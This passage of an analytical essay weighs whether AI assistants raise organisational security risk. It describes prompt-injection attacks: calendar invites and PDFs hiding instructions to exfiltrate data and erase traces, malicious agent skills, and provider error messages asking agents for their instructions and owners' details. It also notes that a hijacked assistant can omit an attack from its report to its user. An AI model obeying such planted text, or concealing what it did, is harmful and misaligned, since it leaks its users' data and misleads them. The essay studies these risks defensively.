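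The calendar tool disguises its instructions as a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it, and it contained instructions for the assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. The PDF tool produced an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement that included an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. Antivirus scanners found nothing wrong with the file, but Proofpoint thought it debatable whether an agent would process text in the part of the file that held the instruction.

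Proofpoint saw advertisements and samples, which don't show that anyone has used the tools successfully. The low price could mean that the technique is easy or that it doesn't work well. Rapid7, another security company, urges caution about AI tools sold to criminals, because outsiders have verified few of the sellers' claims and copycats use the names of defunct products.

The evidence is better for a few other hostile uses. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes injections on live web pages, including a scam page with hidden text meant to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve it. The security firm ESET examined 900,000 publicly listed "skills", which are add-ons for agents, and found thousands that were malicious and tens of thousands that were suspicious (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026)). At most about 1% were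 therefore malicious. ESET counted listings, and some of those skills may have had no users.

### Alibaba Cloud's questions for visiting agents

In December 2026 a developer who calls himself ZengLeiPro wrote on the Chinese forum V2EX that Alibaba Cloud had sent instructions to his AI agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the agent had used the company's official command-line tool normally for about an hour before many of its requests began to fail. Some of the error responses contained a long block of English text addressed to the agent.

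The text contained a request for the computer's login name and public internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's name, model, task, instructions, limits and available tools. An attacker planning a hijacking would want the same information. The developer did not supply any of it, and there is no evidence that other agents did.

The developer repeated the request with a separate program that checked the server's identity, and the response came from Alibaba's own systems. The text appeared only when the request carried the official tool's exact identifying label. He ran all these checks on one computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed the practice on the social network Weibo. It said that frequent requests from an agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure, and that it would stop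 sending such measures as prompts. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because the developer could trigger the text with a single request.

If Alibaba's account is right, this was a defensive injection, like the thousands of web injections meant to detect AI visitors. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *AI Mode* describes a setting that labels requests as coming from an agent. This gives the company a less intrusive way to recognise agents whose owners cooperate, though abusers would presumably leave the setting off.

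The text came from the agent's cloud provider, and a firm that screens incoming email may not think to screen its own provider's error messages. Checking the provider's identity would not have helped. The firm would have needed to stop the agent from sending its instructions or its owner's details to anyone.

### Attackers deceive people too

The best argument on the other side is that organisations were already easy to deceive. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that Americans told the FBI's online crime centre they lost $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Phishing and spoofing, in which criminals pose as somebody the victim trusts, accounted for 191,561 complaints. The FBI puts losses at $3 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier, or take over a real account, to get an employee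 to send money.

Verizon's study also covers breaches that no one reported to the FBI. People played a part in 62% of the breaches it examined, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. That share probably includes mistakes as well as deception. Attackers increasingly use phone calls and other mobile methods, according to the summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). BriefGlance reports that these methods are 40% more successful than phishing by email.

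Help-desk fraud, in which a caller persuades support staff to reset someone else's password, is the closest human equivalent of the Instagram breach, but the FBI's list has no separate figure for it. The list's $2.1 billion figure for "Tech/Customer Support" covers a different fraud, in which criminals pose as support staff to deceive customers.

The known losses from prompt injection are tiny in comparison. The stolen release credentials at Cline did little damage, and nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company. Proofpoint convincingly explains that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people works so well. That would change if people became harder to deceive or assistants gained access to more money.

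Whether an assistant adds to the human risk depends on whether it replaces an employee or works beside one. A support bot replaces the person who would have answered the call, so a firm can compare the two directly. A mailbox assistant gives the attacker a second target, because the employee still reads the mail. If a hostile email deceives the employee with probability *h* and the assistant with probability *a*, and the two are independent, it deceives at least one of them with probability

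1 − (1 − h)(1 − a).

Suppose *h* is 3% and *a* is 0.5%, both invented values. The assistant raises the total from 3% to about 3.5%. But if it also warns the employee about suspicious messages, reducing *h* to 2%, the total falls to about 2.5% and the firm is safer than it was without the assistant. The formula treats both kinds of successful attack as equally harmful, although a hijacked assistant may be able to search a whole file store before anyone notices. The example still shows why a low attack success rate against a model is not enough to determine whether the firm is more or less secure.

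### Models that find and repair flaws

Models can also protect an organisation by finding flaws in its software and responding to intruders. The possible benefit is large, because 31% of the breaches in Verizon's study began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, compared with 13% that began with stolen passwords or other credentials. This was the first time in the study's 19 years that software flaws were the most common starting point. If defenders used models to repair such flaws before attackers exploited them, they could prevent far more breaches than prompt injection is known to have caused.

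Attackers can use models to look for the same flaws. BriefGlance reports that AI has cut the time defenders have to react from months to hours. Verizon (2026) notes that its 2025 data predate the latest models, so the balance may since have changed in either direction.

*AI安全进入下半场，如何管住Agent？*, a TMTPost article from December 2026, gives more recent figures published by Amazon's cloud business. The company blocked about 680,000 attempts to exploit flaws in the first quarter of the year and 6.2 million in the third, nine times as many. Over an unstated period, its response team cut the time it takes to assess a security event and decide what to do from between 200 and 220 minutes to eight. However, Amazon sells cloud security, and deciding faster how to respond does not mean the flaw has been repaired. The figures also do not show how many attempts got through.

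The security benefits and risks of language models usually come from different uses. A firm benefits when its software suppliers use a model to find and fix flaws, even if it has no assistant of its own. A firm that connects an assistant to its email takes on new risk, and doing so doesn't fix any flaws in its software. Attackers who use models to search for flaws threaten both firms equally.

### Twenty times as many deployments

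Models have become harder to hijack while organisations have deployed many more of them. A purely hypothetical calculation shows how these trends could combine:

successful attacks = deployments × attempts per deployment × success rate.

Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have one assistant, that attackers make 100 attempts on each and that 5% succeed. Later there are 20,000 such organisations, and the success rate has fallen to 0.5%:

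1,000 × 100 × 0.05 = 5,000

20,000 × 100 × 0.005 = 10,000.

The models are ten times as resistant, but the number of successful attacks has doubled from 5,000 to 10,000. The success rate would have had to fall to 0.25% to keep the number at 5,000.

The number of victims grows faster than the number of attacks. If attempts are independent, the results are as follows.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
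| Successful attacks | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Average per organisation | 5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an organisation suffers at least one | 99.4% | 39.4% |
| Organisations that suffer at least one | about 994 | about 7,880 |

In the earlier period, attackers mostly hijack the same organisations repeatedly. In the later period, each organisation is less likely to become a victim, so the original 1,000 are safer than they were, but there are nearly eight times as many victims in total. The 19,000 newcomers have gone from no risk of injection to a 39% chance of at least one successful attack. The Gray Swan competition showed that real attempts are not independent, so both periods would probably have fewer victims than this.

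Nobody has measured any of the three inputs for real organisations. Surveys count companies that use AI, and Stein counted downloads of tools, but neither count shows how many assistants can both read outsiders' text and take harmful actions. No one publishes the number of hostile messages that reach those assistants. Khodayari and colleagues counted pages but didn't know how often agents visited them. Researchers measure success rates in laboratories, but they choose the scenarios and often leave out the filters and permission limits used in real deployments. Attempts might also increase as assistants become more valuable targets. If they doubled to 200, the later total would be 20,000.

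The formula leaves out how much harm each successful attack does, which may matter most. Ten thousand attacks that each spoil a summary could do less harm than one that empties a bank account. Firms that gave assistants more access as models improved could lose more money even if fewer attacks succeeded.

### Why the incident figures are unreliable

Much of the evidence of hostile use comes from security companies, which profit when customers worry about it. Proofpoint calls hidden prompts a dangerous new way to attack organisations in a post that promotes its own defences. Its research post is more credible, because there the company admits that criminals still mostly target people, which does not help it sell protection for AI agents.

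News reports can exaggerate further. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a web slowly filling with traps for agents, but it relies partly on Google's scan, which found mainly pranks and experiments. Careless counting would also exaggerate the threat. If Khodayari and colleagues had published every match for the phrases they searched for, their total would have been twice as high.

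Other problems make the figures too low. Companies often have to report stolen personal data, as Meta did, but they rarely have to explain that a hidden instruction caused the theft. Armed forces have even more reason to keep such attacks secret. Some victims never find out about the attack, because a successful injection can also make the assistant omit it from its report to the user.

The official categories also hide cases. If a hijacked assistant paid a thief, the FBI would probably record the loss as business email compromise, and if it leaked files, as a data breach. The FBI's new AI category counts crimes that people commit with AI, such as fraud with cloned voices, not attacks on models. Even this count may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, because victims often cannot tell that a criminal used AI. The FBI confirmed AI's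 role in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. Victims are even less likely to recognise a prompt injection, because the only visible sign may be a wrong payment.

Lists of AI incidents are not a reliable measure of whether language models make organisations less secure. The AI Incident Database includes the theft at Cline, but also deepfakes and ordinary malfunctions. An agent that deletes a database by mistake and one that deletes it on an attacker's orders can look the same in a news report. A rising number of entries could therefore mean more attacks, more errors or just more reporting.

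There is no reason to think that the exaggeration and the undercounting cancel out. The figures are reliable enough to show that ordinary fraud and intrusion still cost far more than any known attacks on models, but not to show how quickly the gap is closing.

### Which organisations are worse off

There is no reliable answer yet for organisations as a whole, because nobody has measured the benefits and harms of language models on the same scale. The question is often easier to answer for a single organisation. A firm that lets one assistant read strangers' mail, open private files and send messages without approval has probably become less secure. This gives outsiders a new way to reach its data, and its employees are as easy to deceive as before unless the assistant also filters out hostile mail.

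The likely loss is modest for most firms, since few criminals seem to be attacking AI assistants so far. That loss is harder to dismiss for a defence contractor or a ministry, because a foreign intelligence service may spend months attacking one target and does not need to profit from it.

A support bot that checks customers' identities with conventional software could be safer than a help desk where a persuasive caller can talk an employee into skipping the check. Using a model to look for flaws in a firm's own code is also likely to improve security, provided the model runs on an isolated computer. The AI Now Institute's experiment showed that hostile files can hijack an agent doing this work, but a hijacked agent there would have no mail or customer records to steal and no way to send anything out.
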